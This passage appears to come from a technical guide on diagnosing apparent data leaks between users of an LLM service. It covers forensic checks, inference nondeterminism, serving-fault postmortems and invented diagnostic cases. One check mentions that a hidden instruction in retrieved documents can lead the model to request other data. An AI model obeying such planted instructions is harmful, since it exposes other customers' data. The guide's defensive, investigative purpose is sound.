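OpenAI instead attributed the conversations to an account takeover. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024), somebody had created them from Sri Lanka at about the same time as successful logins to the account from there. Whiteside said he logs in from Brooklyn. OpenAI thought somebody had added his account to a pool that gives strangers free access to ChatGPT, which would explain why the conversations seemed to come from several unrelated people. In a statement to Android Authority (2024),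 the company said Ars Technica had published its story before OpenAI's fraud and security teams finished investigating.

Whiteside doubted this. He used his nine-character password elsewhere only for a Microsoft account, and he said the conversations had all appeared during a short break. The logins are still better evidence, because a cache mix-up wouldn't produce successful logins from another country. But ChatGPT didn't show users their recent logins at the time, so only OpenAI could check them.

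A search of customers' data would have found these conversations in Whiteside's own account, so an investigator needs to know which account created a text and from where, as well as whether it is real.

### Eight checks

The operator should first save the answer, the exact prompt that reached the engine, the request ID, the server's name and the installed software versions, because logs expire and caches soon overwrite old entries. The checks can then go roughly in this order.

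1. **Search live tenants' data for the text.** If nobody has it, a leak is unlikely, unless the owner has deleted it or the model has reworded it. A match can be a coincidence. If a million eight-digit order numbers are in use, an invented one has a 10⁶ ÷ 10⁸ = 1 per cent chance of being real. A matching name and number together are much stronger evidence.
2. **Check which account created it.** If it was Ben's own account, the login records may point to a takeover.
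3. **Check its date.** The model can't have memorised text that is newer than its training data. Older text remains a possibility, since researchers got ChatGPT to reveal email addresses and phone numbers from its training data in 2023. If the operator has trained the model further on customers' conversations, the date of that training is the one that matters.
4. **Read the full prompt.** If the stranger's details are in it, the model probably just repeated them, and the operator can set aside invention, memorisation and an engine swap. If they aren't, retrieval and tools are unlikely causes, provided the log is complete. The operator should also confirm that the engine ran at all, because a semantic cache can return a finished answer without it.
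5. **If the details were in the prompt, inspect the retrieval and tool logs.** The position paper by Yedi Zhang and colleagues recommends recording each retrieved document's identifier, rank, source and hash. These records can show whether the service fetched the wrong document or asked for the right one and received another. The logs may also contain a hidden instruction. That would explain why the model asked for the data, but the operator would still have to find out why a tool supplied it.
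6. **If they weren't in the prompt, look for requests that shared a connection, cache block or batch with Ben's.** If the owner of the data sent nothing to that server around that time, a swap is very unlikely. Some overlap is normal, though. A customer who always has one request running overlaps with Ben somewhere in the service every time. If the service spreads requests evenly over 50 servers, the two share a server by chance only 2 per cent of the time.
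7. **Rerun Ben's request alone, on a test server with empty caches.** If the stranger's details come back, the cause is in the model or its input, and the operator can rule out a swap with another request. If they don't, the result says little. A model that produces a memorised passage in 5 per cent of attempts will fail to produce it in 20 reruns 36 per cent of the time.
8. **Compare library versions and recent deployments.** If the server runs a version with a known fault, the operator can replay the original group of requests on that version and on the fixed one. If the mix-up occurs only with the old one, that is strong evidence of a library fault.

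### Why a different rerun proves little

An engine that is working properly can give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0, so a different answer on a rerun is not a reliable sign that something foreign got into the first one. The disputed report behind CVE-2026-7141 relied on such differences.

The usual cause is rounding, which depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives this example:

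(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it disappears. On a GPU, the order of addition can change with the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. Other customers' requests can therefore change Ben's answer without any of their text reaching him.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

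The most common answer appeared 78 times. If p_i is the share of runs that gave answer i, the chance that two random runs match is

Σ p_i² ≤ max p_i = 0.078.

A rerun would therefore differ at least 92.2 per cent of the time with no fault at all. Suppose the operator starts with a 1 per cent suspicion of an engine fault, and that such a fault would always make the rerun differ. After seeing a different answer, the probability of a fault is at most

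0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.922) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 per cent.

*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports less variation. When only the other requests in the batch changed, the answers agreed 52.59 per cent of the time. With that figure, the suspicion would rise from 1 to about 2 per cent.

Running the request alone doesn't always remove the variation. On an NVIDIA H100 with default settings, Qi and colleagues ran the same prompt through Qwen3-8B in a batch of one and got different answers. At one point a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough for another token to overtake it. Switching off one attention routine made all the runs identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of GPUs can also change the answer, so a rerun should use the same hardware as the original.

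### Making reruns more useful

Some engines have a deterministic mode, which adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers that Thinking Machines Lab generated with routines of this kind were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang.

In this mode, an operator can run Ben's request alone and then again with the requests that originally shared its batch. The two answers should be identical, so a difference suggests a fault. This test might have exposed vLLM's row-number fault, which was in a type of function that Thinking Machines Lab didn't replace. The lab replaced only the routines that add up many numbers and assumed that simpler ones don't depend on the batch. But if a fault is in one of the replaced routines, deterministic mode will hide it.

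Deterministic mode is slow. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26, and *CoRun* (2026) measured throughput losses of up to 74 per cent. Qi and colleagues' method added less than 1 per cent to the delay of ordinary batching in PyTorch, but it guarantees identical answers only for a fixed batch size, so an operator rerunning a single request would have to fill the rest of the batch with dummy requests. Speed hardly matters for one investigation on a test server, but most services will have produced the original answer in normal mode, so a deterministic rerun may give a different one.

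The operator can instead check the original answer against a trusted copy of the model, using the replay method from the previous section. If the model invented an order number and the service saved the random seed, the copy should produce mostly the same digits. It would be unlikely to produce a number that came from another customer's request. Karvonen and colleagues found that when two correct copies disagree, there are usually only two or three candidate tokens. Rounding is therefore a poor explanation for a whole sentence that doesn't belong in the answer.

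But they combined evidence from hundreds or thousands of tokens, so one short answer may not be enough. Without the seed, the operator can still measure how unlikely each token was, but this method needs roughly five to ten times as many samples to detect some faults and is much worse at distinguishing an invented order number from a real one.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got unusually poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the poor answers to three faults in the company's serving systems. The post mentions no leaks between users, but the faults show how easily a serving problem can look like the model's own mistake.

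| Fault | What failed | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Routing, from 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts | Corrected routing, from 4 September |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English answers | Removed the change on 2 September |
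| Compiler bug, from late August | New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the TPU compiler, and the most probable token could disappear | Removed the change from 4 September and switched to an exact calculation |

The routing fault first affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests over its servers increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour two days later. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so a rerun on a different server could have given a good answer while the user kept getting bad ones.

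Only the compiler bug was in third-party code, and Anthropic's own change had exposed it, much as OpenAI's server change had exposed the redis-py fault. The bug was very hard to reproduce because it depended on the batch size, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time.

Anthropic's tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The test results were also noisy, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which made examples harder to find.

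The company has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production servers. It also added a pre-deployment check for unexpected characters and planned tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy. An operator investigating a leak faces the same privacy problem when searching other tenants' data. A program could search for the reported text and return only the identifiers of matching records, so engineers would not have to read customers' conversations.

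### An invented case with a clear answer

Suppose Ben asks when his order will arrive, and the assistant replies with Ana's name, order number and delivery date. The service looks up each customer's latest order in Redis and adds it to the prompt.

| Finding | What it makes very unlikely |
|---|---|
| Ana has an order with the same number and delivery date | Invented text |
| She placed it yesterday, long after the model's training | Memorised text |
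| Ben's account has no unusual logins, and Ana's order belongs to her account | Account takeover |
| Ana's order was in the prompt that reached the engine | A swap in the engine |
| The server requested Ben's order, and Redis has the correct order stored under that key | Wrong permissions or a bad cache key |
| The prompt contains no foreign instructions | A hidden instruction |

The connection log shows that the previous request on the same connection was for Ana's order, and that the server cancelled it before reading the reply. The server still runs redis-py 4.5.3, which can leave an unread reply on the connection after a cancelled request. On a test server, the operator sends both requests again and cancels the first at the same point. Ben's request returns Ana's order with version 4.5.3 and his own order with 4.5.4.

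The cause is therefore the library, and the model correctly reported what was in the prompt. The operator's code also contributed, because it didn't check who owned the record. If the operator had just repeated Ben's question on another connection, the answer would have been correct, and the operator might have concluded that the model made up the first one.

### An invented case that stays open

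Suppose Ben instead asks for a sample payment reminder, and the assistant writes one to "Maria Keller" about an unpaid invoice for €4,310. Ben reports the reminder ten days later.

A search shows that another tenant once sent an M. Keller an invoice for that amount. This looks like a leak, but the service stores several million invoices, so a coincidence is possible. The invoice is from 2022, before the model's training data ended, so the model could have memorised it. That is unlikely, though, because the invoice doesn't seem to have been public. Keller's name doesn't appear in the prompt or the retrieval logs. The answer didn't come from a semantic cache, because the engine did run.

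The main remaining explanations are that the model invented the text or that the engine swapped data between requests. The other tenant used the service on the same day, but the operator deletes its batch logs after a week and can't tell whether the two requests ran together. That tenant also opted out of prompt storage, and its staff don't remember whether they used the invoice that day. The server ran vLLM 0.26.0, which has the row-number fault, but its batches were far too small to trigger it. That fault is therefore an unlikely cause, though an unknown fault in the engine is still possible.

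The operator reruns the request 20 times and gets 20 different reminders, none of them to Keller. A swap would explain this, but the model could also have invented the name, since a model asked for a sample letter can choose a new one each time. Nobody saved the random seed, so the operator can't use a trusted copy to check whether the model would have chosen "Keller" by itself.

The operator should record the cause as unknown and handle the case as a possible leak. Upgrading vLLM is sensible, but even if the complaints stopped afterward, that wouldn't prove the old version caused this one. Keeping batch logs and seeds for longer would make the next complaint easier to resolve.

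### Why prompts can't test the layers below the model

An operator might hope to find such faults in advance by asking the assistant for other tenants' data. In January 2026, Qiang Zhang and colleagues tried this in their study of a secure multi-tenant system. They set up three departments (human resources, finance and research), each with its own model instance and confidential documents. Prompts from one department then asked for another's secrets, such as employees' salaries. For each pair of departments, the team calculated

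leakage rate = answers that revealed the other department's data ÷ prompts sent,

and then averaged the rates over all six combinations of attacker and target.

No prompt succeeded, though the study doesn't report how many it used. This was expected, because each department's model had no access to the other departments' documents. Requests from different departments never shared a batch or a KV cache, so the test couldn't have triggered a swap between them. Sharing an engine wouldn't have been enough to make it a good test of these faults, because they depend on batch sizes, timing and cancelled requests, which the wording of a question doesn't control.

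The study's 92 per cent success rate comes from a separate set of 55 tests. The abstract links these tests to prompt-based leakage, but according to the appendix they exclude it. In 35 of them, the team tried to get into the departments' databases with guessed or leaked passwords, and got in twice. In the other 20, the team checked log entries for exposed data and found it in two. Neither set of tests sent different tenants' requests through one engine at the same time.

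A test for mix-ups between tenants' data would have to run under a realistic load, with large batches and some cancelled requests, and have a marker planted in each test tenant's data.
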